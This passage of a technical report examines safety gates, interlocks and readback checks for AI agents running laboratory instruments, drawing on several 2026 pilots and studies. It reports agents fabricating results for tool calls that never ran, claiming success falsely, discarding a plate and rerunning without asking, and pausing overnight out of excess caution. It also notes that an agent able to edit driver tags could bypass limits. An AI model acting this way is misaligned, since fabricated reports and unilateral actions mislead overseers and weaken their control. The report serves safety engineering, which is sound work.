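- The speed is within its limit.
- A continuous movement, called a jog, does not last too long.

The team tested these checks by giving 50 dangerous requests to each of four language models, for a total of 200 trials. When the safety rules were only in the models' instructions, 15 unsafe commands got through, including at least one from each model. Nine of the 15 were excessively large moves. When the code enforced the rules, no unsafe command got through.

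The 15 failures are good evidence against relying on instructions alone, although newer models might produce fewer. The zero mainly confirms that the programmers wrote the rules correctly for these requests, because code that compares a number with a limit gives the same answer every time.

All the trials used a simulated motor controller. On real equipment, an end-of-travel switch could stick, and the code would accept its false signal. A motor could also stay within its own limits and still hit a detector that someone had left in its path. The trials also didn't measure false blocks, because refusal was the correct response to all 50 requests. The rule against moving more than half the travel, for instance, will sometimes stop a long move that an experiment needs.

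APEXA also has a safeguard for commands that never ran. When Tripathi and colleagues asked models to compare two calibrations, some returned a complete report, with a table of results and the sizes of files that did not exist. One cause was the messaging service between the model and the laboratory, which sometimes dropped a tool call without reporting an error. The light at Three Mile Island showed that the control system had sent a signal to the valve, but here the agent could treat an action as successful when no command had gone out.

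The safeguard compares the model's reply with the record of tools that actually ran. If the reply contains a tool call but nothing ran, the safeguard rejects the reply and makes the model try again. After repeated failures, it reports that nothing ran. Even a genuine record proves only that a program ran. The researchers point out, for example, that a fitting program can report success while returning nearly the same value it started with.

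### Trial runs on a digital copy

The Duke simulator ignores whatever earlier scripts left behind, while Google's VERID, a system for liquid-handling robots, keeps a continuous record. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a "digital twin" of the robot's work area, a digital copy that lists the position of every plate, the volume in every well and the condition of every pipette tip.

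Each time the agent proposes a block of commands, VERID duplicates this copy and runs the commands on the duplicate, skipping any waiting periods. It rejects the block if a well would overflow, a tip would draw air from an empty well or a pipette would hit a closed lid. When the agent sends the block to the robot, VERID checks it again against the current version of the copy, which may have changed since the first test.

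In one experiment, the agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough together, but the row of tips was 72.0 millimetres long and the trough was 71.2. The move failed the trial run. The agent then changed its plan to mix the liquid with seven tips and take samples with four tips at a time, and the new plan passed.

The results were still wrong. The eighth tip seemed to deliver 28 to 47 percent less dye than it should. When the agent repeated the procedure with the first tip left out of the mixing instead of the eighth, the low reading moved to the first tip. The eighth tip had been delivering the right amount. Mixing had left a film of dye inside the other seven, which added about 4.9 microlitres to each intended dose of 12. The trial run had prevented a collision, but the agent's workaround for the refusal introduced an error that the copy could not represent.

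Another experiment diluted dyes in 11 steps, each of which should have halved the concentration. For three of the four dyes, each step reduced it by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5. At a factor of 1.45 per step, the last well would have been diluted about 60 times instead of 2,048. The trial run did not catch the error because every movement was physically possible. It was found with a plate reader, which measures how much light each well absorbs. The agent suspected poor mixing, and a person watching the video found that the tips were working too close to the bottom of the wells, and sometimes pressing against it. The agent then kept the tips 1.5 millimetres above the bottom and mixed each well by drawing liquid from near the bottom and releasing it near the surface. Together, these changes brought the average factor to between 1.92 and 1.99.

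If the copy is wrong, every later check starts from the same mistake, including a second check before the robot moves. VERID updates the copy with information from the robot, but a message that a transfer has finished does not show how much liquid arrived. These experiments used food colouring and water, so the errors were harmless. If a procedure had to keep a reactive chemical below a certain amount, the robot would need to measure the amount before the dangerous step, for instance by weighing the container, and correct the copy.

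### Checking the record after a restart

A saved record lets an agent resume work after an interruption. In the experiment with the trough, communication with the robot failed while it was diluting the fourth dye, and the agent continued from that point without repeating the first three. But a record is also most likely to be wrong after an interruption, because the software may have recorded a step that the robot didn't finish.

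*La Agente Óptima* (Müller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious approach. An agent planned experiments for a robot that pumps chemicals through a reactor under bright light. Over five days and 23 valid experiments, it raised the yield from 30 to 59 percent. A program called RoBridge, on the robot's own computer, tracks which of nine phases the robot is in, such as idle, running or waiting for a technician, and rejects any request from the agent that does not fit the current phase.

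When RoBridge restarts, it compares the saved phase with what is running. Experiments run inside the program, so a restart ends them. If the record shows that an experiment was under way, RoBridge puts the robot into an error phase and marks the unfinished runs as failed. A technician must confirm the set-up again before any chemistry can resume. Müller and colleagues describe this as a design feature and do not report it happening during the campaign.

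The comparison covers the software but not the chemicals. RoBridge has no sensor that can detect whether a vial contains the right solution, so a technician has to inspect the vials and confirm them by signing in at the robot's own screen, which the agent cannot reach over the network. The confirmation is therefore independent of the agent's beliefs, but a person can misread a label, and a vial that was full in the morning may be nearly empty by evening.

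RoBridge also checks each request against the equipment's known limits, but its information about those limits was incomplete. The first run failed because the instrument that analyzed the product rejected one of the run's time settings. The agent's monitoring script had already queued a second run with the same setting, which the agent then had to stop. The agent changed the setting from 1.64 to 1.6 seconds, which the instrument listed as acceptable, but the original number had been correct. The mistake was that the request left out the type of measurement, so the instrument defaulted to one that did not suit the experiment. With only the agent's first change, the instrument would probably have accepted the request and made the wrong measurement, because a request can pass a check even when the agent hasn't fixed the mistake that the check detected.

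If RoBridge cannot determine whether an experiment is still running, it reports "unknown" and leaves the experiment alone. The Duke gate instead blocks a script when it cannot reach its simulator. Both choices make sense because refusing a new calibration changes nothing, whereas shutting down a healthy reaction over a failed status check would ruin it.

The same agent handled missing information less well on another robot, which measured the angle at which droplets met a surface. The agent's script recorded every failed measurement as 180 degrees, an extremely poor result. When a lamp shifted slightly and the camera could not outline two of the droplets, the software that chose the next experiment treated those mixtures as bad, although they were close to the best found so far. The agent later identified the mistake, and its new script repeated failed measurements and left the result blank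 if they still failed. A gate must also distinguish missing readings from real ones, because a program that stores a missing pressure reading as zero would report a pressurised vessel as safe to open.

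## The Model Hardware Standard pilots of 2026

The teams at Duke and Toronto each had to build their own gate, which protected one laboratory's equipment. On 27 August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, previewed the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a common specification for connecting AI agents to instruments. MHS puts safety limits in the software of each device. The project began as a collaboration with HHMI Janelia Research Campus, a biology research centre in Virginia, and Anthropic first opened it to a limited group of laboratories and manufacturers.

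### Drivers, tags and the reference file

A driver is software that translates between a computer and a device. Each manufacturer tends to write its own, so getting a robot arm, a liquid handler and a plate reader to work together can take weeks. MHS drivers all use the same few commands. A "read" command gets a value, such as a temperature, and a "write" command sets one. Laboratories already had standards for communicating with devices. *Model Hardware Standard*, an analysis by the technology company noze, points to SiLA 2, which dates from 2018. The main novelty of MHS is that each driver also carries a description of the device for an AI model to read.

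The description starts with tags, which are plain-language notes about things the code may not reveal, such as the weight of a robot arm. Users can write the tags themselves or have an agent interview them about the equipment. The driver then generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can change and which safety limits the driver will enforce. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a vendor that limits the speeds and angles at which an AI may move a heavy arm.

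An agent can control the device through MCP (a widely used protocol for connecting AI models to software), typed commands or code files. A code file chains many commands and runs without the agent, which helps when a task lasts for hours or moves faster than a model can reason. Since the agent doesn't review each command as it is sent, the limits have to apply to code files as well.

A standard "read" command does not guarantee a measured value. A heater's driver could return the last temperature somebody set in response to "get temperature", and the reply would have the right format and units even if the heater had burned out. noze traces MHS to a shared record at Janelia that holds the current values for a microscope system that previously needed seven separate programs. Any program that connects to the record can read it, so adding a camera now takes minutes instead of days. But if a gate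 uses such a record, the record needs to show whether each value came from a sensor, and when.

### Limits enforced in the driver

A driver can reject a write command that exceeds a limit, whether the command came from the agent or from a script. This includes scripts that the Duke gate blocks for choosing their next step from a measurement. According to *Holding the Light* (2026), by the quantum computer maker QuEra, MHS enforces limits, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the model.

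The driver's limits are independent of the model, but less independent than process plants require a safeguard to be, because the driver is still part of the ordinary control path. If a heater's relay sticks closed, the driver can reject every request above 60 °C while the temperature climbs past 100 °C. If the driver crashes, its limits may stop working too. A hazardous heater would still need a separate thermostat that cuts the power.

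The limit itself can also be wrong. If a technician tells the interviewing agent that an arm may move at 250 millimetres per second and the agent records 250 centimetres, the driver will enforce a limit ten times too high. A person can catch this by clearing the area, sending a command slightly above the intended limit and checking whether the driver refuses it.

Separate limits on each device also miss unsafe combinations. An arm can safely reach into a liquid handler, and the handler can safely lower its pipettes, but not at the same time. A check therefore has to read both positions before either device moves.

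Operators also need to control who can change the drivers. If an agent can edit a tag and regenerate the reference file, or send commands through the manufacturer's original software, it can bypass a limit without the driver refusing a command. QuEra (2026) states in its press release that agents operate within the declared limits "by default", but this wording does not specify who can change the default.

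Outsiders cannot yet settle these questions. When noze looked on 29 August, it found no public specification, licence, conformance test or written security model. Anthropic has promised to make the standard open source and to release findings from the preview with it, as part of its guidance on safe use. As of early December, Anthropic does not appear to have published the specification, a conformance test or those findings. Without a conformance test, buyers have no common way to check whether a driver advertised as supporting MHS refuses a forbidden command.

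### Six faults at Carnegie Mellon

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used MHS for dose-response experiments, which measure how an effect changes with the concentration of a substance. An agent coordinated a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras across three computers. Anthropic's short summary of the pilot describes the equipment and reports that experiments ran about three times faster. According to noze, which drew on longer accounts by Anthropic's partners, the team also induced six faults, and the system blocked all six before any device moved.

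noze does not describe the sensors behind the checks, but the nature of each fault suggests what a check would have had to read.

| Fault | What the check probably read | A related problem the same reading could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Missing plate | A camera image or a sensor where the plate should be | The wrong plate in the right place |
| Rotated plate | An image or sensor that distinguishes one end of the plate from the other | A correctly placed plate with the wrong contents |
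| Busy reader | The status on the reader's screen | A frozen screen that still shows "ready" |
| Disconnected camera | The connection, or a failed request for a new image | A connected camera that keeps sending an old image |
| Unreachable device | The absence of a reply within a time limit | A device that replies but has jammed |
| Active emergency stop | The stop circuit, or a software flag that follows it | A person within reach who has not pressed the button |

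The value of the missing-plate test depends on how the researchers created the fault. If they removed a plate that the software still listed, the check must have used a camera or another sensor. If they only deleted the plate from the software's list, the check needed no measurement, and it might not detect when a colleague took a plate away.

Readbacks were hard to get from the other equipment. The plate reader has no programming interface, only an on-screen window, so the driver presumably had to read its status from that window or infer it from earlier commands. The robot arm runs job files placed in a folder. A new file shows that the software sent a command, but doesn't confirm that the arm has moved.

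Six trials give very little evidence of how reliable the checks are. Checks that miss one fault in ten would still have a 53 percent chance of catching six in a row, and checks that miss 39 percent would have about a 5 percent chance. To show with 95 percent confidence that the checks miss fewer than one fault in 100, the team would need about 300 trials without a miss. Repetition matters less for a check that compares a status code with a list than for one that uses a camera to recognize a rotated plate under changing light.

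The researchers also chose the faults, and they may have written the checks with those faults in mind. All six faults were present before the work began, so the tests did not cover faults that arise partway through, such as a plate slipping out of the gripper. noze gives no figure for false blocks.

The agent also made a decision that no driver limit would cover. The first dose-response curve levelled off, and the agent concluded that the highest concentration, 200 micrograms per millilitre, was too high. It discarded the plate, repeated the run with a maximum of 100 and accepted the new result without asking anyone. The diagnosis was probably right, but a faulty dilution, like the one in Google's dye experiment, can also distort a curve, and discarding the plate made that possibility harder to investigate.

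### A laser that looked locked

QuEra's computers control individual atoms with lasers, and each laser has to stay at an exact frequency. A feedback loop holds it there with constant small corrections, and engineers call the laser "locked" while this works. Vibration or a blocked beam can break the lock, and the computer then has to stop. An expert needs 5 to 10 minutes to restore the lock.

Filters inside the laser let it settle at any of several wavelengths, called modes. A large disturbance can push the laser into another mode, too far away for the fine controls to bring it back. The laser can stay in the new mode even after the coarse control returns to its old position. It then sits steadily at the wrong wavelength and, as QuEra puts it, looks locked.

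Evidence that a laser is locked usually comes from an optical cavity, typically a pair of mirrors between which light builds up only at certain, regularly spaced frequencies. A steady cavity signal shows that the laser is holding one of these many frequencies, but the signal can look much the same at each. A controller that read only this signal could therefore lock the laser to the wrong frequency and report success.

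QuEra's new controller also compares the laser's wavelength with an absolute reference, and it reports success only if both this reading and the cavity signal are right. It needs both because the cavity signal can confirm that the laser is steady but can't confirm the mode. Instruments that measure absolute wavelength are usually too coarse to confirm that a laser is steady to within about a kilohertz, the precision QuEra gives as an illustration.

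### 695 recoveries in 700 trials

Claude wrote the controller by experimenting on a test laser through MHS. noze describes a cycle in which separate instances of the model proposed an improvement, wrote it into the program, ran the program on the laser, and read the log to decide what to change. The cycle ran hundreds of times overnight. The resulting program reads the instruments, identifies the type of disturbance, and adjusts only the relevant controls, which may be just one or two if the frequency has barely moved. People reviewed the work, and QuEra's laser specialist stopped the agent more than once from pursuing something that looked right but was not.

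For the final test, QuEra caused seven types of disturbance 100 times each and gave the controller no information about them. The controller returned the laser to the right wavelength in 695 of the 700 trials. Recovery took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds when the wavelength had not changed, and about 10 to 14 seconds after the largest jumps. In the other five trials, the controller did not report success, and the laser was back on target before the next trial. Over the weeks of the pilot, the laser jumped modes on its own 43 times, and the system recovered it every time.

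The controller in these trials was a fixed program that an agent wrote and engineers can inspect, with no AI model running. The 99.3 percent success rate therefore applies to that program, and an agent operating the laser directly might do better or worse.

All five misses had the same cause, which QuEra attributes to a condition of the test rig rather than to the program. A machine on which that condition is common might therefore fail to recover much more often, and one without it might almost always recover.

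The most important result for safety is that the controller never reported success in the wrong mode in 700 trials, so the true rate of such false reports is probably below about 0.4 percent. But some disturbances, such as a briefly blocked beam, may not push the laser into another mode. If only two of the seven types could do so, the relevant number of trials would be 200, and the upper limit would rise to 1.5 percent. Also, if the wavelength reference drifted and QuEra used the same instrument to score the trials, a wrong wavelength would have counted as a success.

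In a second project, Claude itself adjusted the 12 settings that determine how steady the lock is, and QuEra did measure the result with a separate instrument that the agent could not influence. It did so because an agent that makes thousands of adjustments to improve one reading may improve only that reading. Claude evaluated about 12,500 candidate settings, and the system reversed any that broke the lock. The agent's settings matched a specialist's manual tuning across most of the range. They also suppressed noise near 220 kilohertz that the specialist had missed because the usual instruments did not show it.

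The published figures for these projects differ. QuEra says in its blog post and press release that its specialists spent two to three weeks on an earlier recovery program. noze, summarizing a separate account that QuEra wrote to accompany Anthropic's announcement, says they spent several months. noze also cites that account for the earlier program's 58 percent success rate, which the blog post and press release omit. For the tuning, QuEra reports a fivefold drop in noise in the post and release, while noze reports a drop by a factor of about ten, from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts. Both tuning figures may be right, because the fivefold figure is for frequency noise and the millivolt figure is for the error the agent was trying to minimize.

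### Experiments that waited all night

Claude often stopped to ask for confirmation before actions it judged even slightly risky, according to noze, and some experiments at QuEra stayed paused all night because nobody was there to answer. noze counted 363 experiments in 16 hours of the tuning project, or about 23 an hour, so a question left unanswered from 11 p.m. to 8 a.m. could have prevented about 200 experiments.

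QuEra's team preferred these pauses to an agent that was not cautious enough. A pause does little harm to a laser on a test bench, but a heated reaction might not be safe to leave for nine hours. The pauses also depended on the agent's own estimate of risk, which can be too high or too low.

Operators could avoid much of the waiting by deciding in advance which settings the agent may change freely and having the driver refuse any other change. The agent would need a person only for those other changes, and it could work on other experiments while it waited.

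### Bubbles at Genentech

Genentech, a biotechnology company, used MHS to automate a test that measures how much protein a sample contains. One of Claude's tasks was to find the best pipetting speed for each of two liquids. It arrived at about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for a thicker protein solution, and Genentech's experts considered both values reasonable. Claude also recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip.

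Thick solutions form bubbles easily. Bubbles distort the volume the pipette draws up, disturb the sensors that detect the liquid's surface and spoil the final optical reading. When bubbles caused an error, Claude retried in the same well with different settings, which agitated the liquid and made more bubbles. R&D World and Anthropic both report that Claude misread the errors as software failures, but Anthropic does not mention that the retries made the problem worse.

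Retrying makes sense for many software errors because a failed request often changes nothing, but a failed attempt to draw up liquid can change the liquid. The agent misunderstood the physical cause of the failure. A limit on speed or position would not have blocked its retries, because each was a permitted, ordinary pipetting command in a well that the agent was supposed to use.

The researchers told Claude that bubbles were responsible and that it should move to a clean well and mix less. It did so for the rest of the run, and the team saved the lesson in a set of reusable instructions. This should help with the next foaming sample, but not with a physical problem that nobody has written down. A more general safeguard would allow only one or two retries in the same well, then require new evidence or a person's decision. This would stop the agent from making things worse even when nobody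 knew the cause.

At Tetsuwan Scientific, another of Anthropic's partners, a camera detected bubbles in a tube that a robot arm was holding. The system looked for other devices in the laboratory and messaged staff to propose spinning the tube gently in a centrifuge. The proposal relied on the agent's interpretation of the image, but a person could assess it before the arm moved.

Later tests suggest that misreading a physical situation is a wider problem. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026) compared how five recent Claude models behaved in six everyday situations, first in written descriptions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always acted safely in the written versions, but with the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.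 The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so the figure does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use, and they did not present the study as a finding from the MHS preview. A robot can carry a knife across a room without exceeding any limit on its speed or angles, so a check would have to detect that the recipient was a small child to block the handover.

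## An AI agent on a scanning tunnelling microscope: when the state cannot be read directly

Some instruments have no sensor for the condition that matters most, so whoever runs them has to infer it from the results. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*. At Boston College, they gave language models control of a scanning tunnelling microscope, which images individual atoms.

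### A tip that nobody can see

The microscope holds a sharp metal tip about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) above a surface and applies a voltage between the two. A tiny current crosses the gap and changes steeply with the gap's width. As the tip scans back and forth, the instrument moves it up and down to keep the current steady, and the record of those movements becomes an image.

Most of the current flows through the few atoms at the end of the tip, so their arrangement determines the quality of the image. If the tip ends in two points, each feature appears twice. A loose cluster of atoms on the tip leaves streaks in the image, but so can debris on the surface. Nobody can look at the end of the tip to find out which caused them.

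Physicists repair a bad tip by conditioning it, which means applying a voltage pulse or pressing the tip gently into the surface. This can take an expert hours. Either treatment can sharpen the tip, blunt it or make it pick up a cluster of atoms, and physicists cannot predict which will happen. In one run at Boston College, an agent applied two pulses. The first left the tip with several points, and the second sharpened it.

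Cheng and colleagues use "public states" for the information that the instrument's interface supplies, such as the voltage setting. Hidden states affect the measurements, but the interface does not show them. One example is the shape of the tip. An agent that knows tips can be blunt or doubled can look for signs of either. An unmodelled state is a hidden state missing from the agent's model of the experiment, such as a fault it has never considered. The agent has no reason to look for it until the measurements stop making sense.

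No sensor can observe the atoms at the very end of a microscope's tip while it is in use. Some other hidden states could be measured by adding a sensor, as with the relief valve's position at Three Mile Island.

### How Quailbot handles a command

The team connected the models to the microscope through Quailbot, software that supplies an agent's tools and keeps its records. A human operator writes a file that lists every setting the agent may read or change and every action it may take. The agent has four tools, which let it read a value, set a value, change a value gradually, and start a named action such as a pulse. According to PyPI's *Quailbot*, the page for an earlier release, only a separate calibration step can add new commands to the file.

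Quailbot compares each call with the file before anything reaches the microscope. Calls that would change something stay blocked until the operator enables them. After each permitted change, Quailbot automatically takes the measurements the operator has linked to it, such as a new image. It returns them to the model before the model chooses its next step. If a measurement fails, the log records a failure.

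This design removes one weakness of agents that check their own work, because the model cannot skip the readback. The operator must still decide which measurement to pair with each action, and a poor choice can leave an important effect unmeasured. During training, for example, an agent used the gradual tool to raise the strength of a "shake", a series of small presses into the surface, and each shake then lasted far longer than planned. The mistake was not obvious from the readbacks, and the operator corrected it.

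### Two unaided successes

After this training, Cheng and colleagues deliberately damaged a tip and gave GPT-5.6 Sol a written task, which it finished in 70.8 minutes without further help. The agent scanned repeatedly to check the effects of its treatments. When one partial image showed a bump rising toward the tip, it withdrew the tip instead of finishing the scan. It also shook the tip more gently than its teacher had in training, using a tenth of the control setting.

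Claude Opus 5 then succeeded with a different tip in 116 minutes of active operation. By this time the motor that moves the tip to new areas had jammed, and the written task mentioned the fault. The agent made four short moves, of 300, 500, 200 and 200 steps, and checked the result of each. In the earlier run, when the motor was working properly, every move had been longer than 1,000 steps.

GPT-5.4 mini, a weaker model, failed with the same instructions. It began with moves of 200 and 500 steps but then repeatedly used 1,000 to 3,000, so the warning about the jam was not enough to prevent failure. A software limit on the size of each move would have applied to every model, however well it used the warning.

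A human expert judged the final images after the runs, so the result did not depend on the agents' own reports. The team also calculated a score. A regular grid of atoms produces four bright peaks when software breaks an image down into its repeating patterns, and the score measures how far those peaks stand out:

```
score = average of the four peaks' (height − typical background)
        divided by the typical variation in the background
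```

The agents' successful tips scored between 79.5 and 295.4. The images taken before the runs scored between 20.7 and 41.6, and three unsuccessful runs scored 19.0, 25.3 and 25.7.

A laboratory could use such a score as a permissive for starting a long measurement, but it would also need to check the weakest peak. The score is an average, so two strong peaks can partly make up for two missing ones. A bent tip that a person had tried to repair scored 46.0, better than any of the starting images, although it showed peaks in only one direction. The agent could not use either check to predict whether the next pulse would help.

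### Six thousand steps and 6.5 nanometres

Nobody told the agent when the motor first jammed. It noticed that something was wrong and guessed that the motor had moved the tip off the crystal and onto the glue holding the crystal, so it commanded longer moves. Later it recognized that the number of steps it had commanded did not show how far the tip had travelled, but it still did not identify the jam.

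The operator then told the agent about the fault and raised the motor's drive voltage from 170 to 180 volts, a common remedy. The agent could not change the voltage itself because the operators had disabled that setting for safety. It next sent three commands of 2,000 steps each in the same direction, which moved the tip about 6.5 nanometres in total, or roughly a thousandth of a nanometre per step. Many of the study's images were 50 nanometres wide, so the tip was still over almost the same spot. The agent did eventually obtain a good tip, as the expert confirmed.

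Cheng and colleagues measured the 6.5 nanometres afterwards by finding the same defects in images that Quailbot had already collected before and after the commands. Ordinary software could make this comparison after every move and report the distance to the agent, or refuse another long move until the distance was plausible.

Such a check would be better at detecting a jam than at confirming a move. If the same pattern of defects reappears, the tip has hardly moved, but a different pattern may mean either that the tip has reached a new area or that its end has changed enough to alter the image. A position sensor on the motor would show which had happened. It would also make the system safer, because a jam can clear without warning, and an agent that has responded to the jam with longer commands might then send the tip much farther than it intended.

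### The bent tip and the dirty surface

In another test, the operator deliberately bent a tip and loaded it into the microscope without telling the agent. The agent soon reported that it could see the grid of atoms. The operator rejected the report, and the agent kept working. It reached a clean area with a stable tip but could not resolve the atoms, and it stopped after trying every treatment it had.

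The agent found a useful clue in the current, which kept jumping to 3 nanoamperes. Such a jump usually means that the tip has touched the surface, but these came over smooth areas rather than the visible debris. The agent proposed that a second point on the tip was also carrying current, but never considered that the whole tip was bent. The operator, who knew about the bend, then tried to condition the tip and could not get a full image either. The agent may have missed the bend partly because the measurements were not enough to identify one. A photograph taken through an ordinary optical microscope before loading clearly shows the bend.

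A new agent run with a straight tip also failed, after 222 minutes. Every area the agent could reach was dirty, and it recommended replacing or reshaping the tip. The operator exposed fresh surface by turning the sample holder 120 degrees, which cannot be done through software. The agent then succeeded in 29 minutes with a single mild shake. The tip had probably been close to good already, and the agent's advice could have led the operator to discard it.

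In all three cases, the agents' explanations came from their training, which had covered doubled tips, dirty surfaces and glue. A longer list of possible faults would have helped with the jam, but less with the bend, because different faults can produce the same readings.

### How often models find the missing explanation

These were single runs, so they do not show how often a model overlooks an unmodelled state. *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (Isogawa, Okabe et al., 2026) measured how often a different mistake occurred. In that study, an agent ran a magnetic sensor made from a defect in diamond. The agent set a microwave frequency slightly wrong, which shifted a later signal, and it did not connect the two until a person advised it.

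The team gave three models the project's records from five different points before that advice and counted how often they suggested the leftover error. GPT-5.4 suggested it in 7 of 100 attempts at its lowest reasoning setting, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 55 of 100 at its second-highest. Newer models did better, and longer reasoning generally helped.

But longer reasoning also produced more false discoveries. In a second test, the models judged whether a measurement contained a particular signal. GPT-5.5 wrongly reported the signal in about 15 percent of the empty measurements at its lowest reasoning setting and 53 percent at its highest. When the researchers required the models to calculate the expected signal first, the rate stayed below 4 percent for every model and setting. An agent could check for the jammed motor in the same way, by calculating how far 2,000 steps should move the tip and then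 comparing that with the images.

### Stale views and uncertain outcomes in "Words to World"

*Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that tests how agents keep track of physical conditions. It covers 12 combinations of models and agent software on 11 kinds of task, including laboratory work, household devices and building with Lego. Most of the tasks run in simulators or on recorded data.

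In the laboratory task, each camera view carries a version number for the state of the laboratory. Before the agent's next action, the software checks that the agent's observation is recent enough, and also checks liquid volumes, contamination rules and the order of steps. The simulator can make an action only partly succeed. If the agent cannot tell what an action did, it has to obtain new evidence and correct its understanding of the laboratory's state before it tries again. An attempt fails the strict test if the effect of any action is still unknown at the end, even if the experiment produced the right liquids.

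This would have helped at Genentech, where an agent's retries made bubbles worse. But a version number is harder to maintain outside a simulator, which makes every change itself and can count each one. In a real laboratory, a colleague can move a plate without updating the version number, so a gate there also needs a limit on the age of each observation.

The laboratory scores ranged from 59 to 85 out of 100. Each score is a weighted average in which checking the state by camera counts for 20 points, so an agent could lose all 20 and still score 80. The average, which Dai and colleagues use as their main result, is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would pass the strict test.

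Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code software had the best result on 15 household tasks with deadlines or waiting times, meeting every time requirement in 10 of them. Agents often scheduled an action correctly, but the device was not in the required condition when the time came. In an object-recognition task, agents did not look more often when more of the object was hidden.

Lego building requires placing each brick within 3 millimetres of its target. Six of the 12 combinations of model and software completed no structures. GPT-6 Astra completed half of the structures with OpenAI's Codex software but only 10 percent with another program, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model.

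When bricks slipped or fell, GPT-6 recovered in 4 of 10 cases and Claude Opus 5 in 5 of 10, although adding the published counts for the other outcomes does not give a total of 10 for either model. In one case, a structure drifted about 21 millimetres, and GPT-6 treated this as minor settling and kept using the old coordinates. In another, Claude reported a successful recovery while the supporting bricks were about 70 millimetres out of place. Both agents had evidence of the change. A program that compared the measured position with the planned one could have blocked placement of the next brick.

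### When a permissive has nothing to measure

A permissive needs a quantity that can be measured and compared with a limit. A gate cannot evaluate a condition such as "the tip is sharp". If the software uses the agent's opinion instead, the gate does not check the agent's belief independently. The designer can instead add a sensor, or have the agent run a small test or call a person.

A probing action is a small action taken mainly to reveal a state. Yuan and Holladay (2026), in *I Won't Know Until I Try*, built a robot planner that uses them. The robot pushes an object slightly to see whether it moves, draws a line to see whether a pen has ink, or pulls a drawer to see whether it is locked. The planner records separately whether it has made a test and whether the result was positive. Otherwise, it could confuse an untested drawer with a locked one and keep pulling the locked one. The robot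 also observes the scene again after each test, because pushing a mug to see whether it moves may leave it somewhere else.

Scanbot's *Automation*, a page about software for scanning tunnelling microscopes, describes probing the tip's shape by pressing the tip gently into clean metal and then scanning the dent. This requires clean metal next to the sample. The press may also reshape the tip, so the test is not fully reversible, and the dent records the tip's shape at the moment of contact.

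Whether a test is worth its time depends on the alternative. *D-World* (2026), a paper on robot planning, gives a simple condition:

```
test first if q < 1 − (cost of the test / cost of failure)
```

Here q is the chance that the action would succeed without a test. A test takes time in every case, while acting at once wastes time only when the action fails, which has probability 1 − q. Suppose a short trial move of the motor takes 2 minutes and an undetected jam wastes 40. The threshold for q is then 1 − 2/40, or 0.95, so the agent should test unless it is at least 95 percent sure that the motor works. The formula assumes that the test is harmless and always gives the right answer.

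It also assumes that somebody knows q, which is a serious problem for unmodelled states. An agent that has never considered a jam will set q close to 1 and skip the test. The designer should therefore require certain tests at fixed points, such as before the first long move of each session, however confident the agent is.

Some actions are too dangerous to take without first checking the conditions they depend on. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for identifying them, based on whether the robot can undo the action. The paper's simulated Moon rover classifies every condition as verified, refuted or unverified. It may take a reversible action, such as reaching for a spare part, if no condition is known to be false. It may take an irreversible action, such as pulling a module out of a live power unit, only if every condition is verified.

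Under the strict rule and with accurate sensors, the rover took no hazardous irreversible action in 21,000 simulated trials. Under a looser rule, which allowed any action whose conditions were not known to be false, it took such actions in about 7 percent of trials. Nearly all of those cases involved a condition that the rover had never checked or had checked without a clear result, and false inventory entries caused almost none. With 5 percent of sensor readings wrong, the strict rule allowed a hazardous action in only 2 of 1,000 trials.

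If no sensor can verify a condition, the rule permanently blocks the irreversible action. Applied strictly to the microscope, it would forbid every voltage pulse, because nobody can undo a pulse or know beforehand that it will help. Physicists accept this risk because a bad pulse usually wastes some time or, at worst, ruins a tip. An interlock can still limit the damage by capping the pulse voltage and withdrawing the tip when the current jumps. Accepting the same uncertainty would be reckless where a bad outcome could injure someone.

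Adding a sensor is the best option where a suitable one exists. QuEra, for example, used a wavelength reference to detect a laser locked in the wrong mode. For the microscope, this could mean adding a position sensor to the motor and photographing each tip before loading it. A common interface such as the Model Hardware Standard would not have revealed the bend, because software cannot supply a measurement that the hardware does not make.

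Only a person can check or change the remaining conditions, such as the angle of the sample holder. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a robot that learns from past outcomes when human help is likely to be useful. Such learning could reduce unnecessary calls, but the agent with the bent tip had no reason to ask for help while it judged that it had succeeded. Fixed triggers are safer. The software should call someone after a set number of failed treatments, or when the measured movement differs from the commanded one. The person should then inspect the equipment itself, not just the agent's screen.

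## A worked design: an AI agent that opens a pressurised reactor

People sometimes open vessels that are under pressure, even though the pressure in a closed vessel is easy to measure. On 13 March 2001, three workers at a plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia, began to unbolt the cover of a waste tank that had received nothing for more than 10 hours. According to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) report *Thermal Decomposition Incident* (2002), the hot plastic inside was still decomposing and giving off gas. Some of the plastic had hardened in the vent line, where the pressure gauge was mounted, and in the drain connections that workers were supposed to use to check for pressure. After the workers had removed 22 of the 44 bolts, the 1,750-pound cover blew off and killed all three.

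The CSB believes that the workers relied mainly on knowing that the process had stopped, and possibly on the gauge. An AI agent whose record ended with "reaction finished, vented, 0.0 bar" could easily reach the same conclusion. The design below covers a smaller version of the job, in which an agent asks to open a laboratory reactor. The design's numbers are illustrative.

### The reactor and its four permissives

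The reactor is a two-litre steel vessel that runs at 120 °C and 5 bar above atmospheric pressure. A robot arm lifts the lid, which is 20 centimetres across and weighs 10 kilograms. The reactor and the arm stand in an enclosure that a person can step into. The agent controls the heating, stirring and feeds through a laboratory server, but only a safety controller can unlock the lid. The safety controller is a small separate computer with its own sensors, and the agent cannot change the controller's program or limits.

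| Condition | Source of the agent's belief | Separate sensor | Greatest age | What holds it until the lid is closed | Safe state if the reading is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
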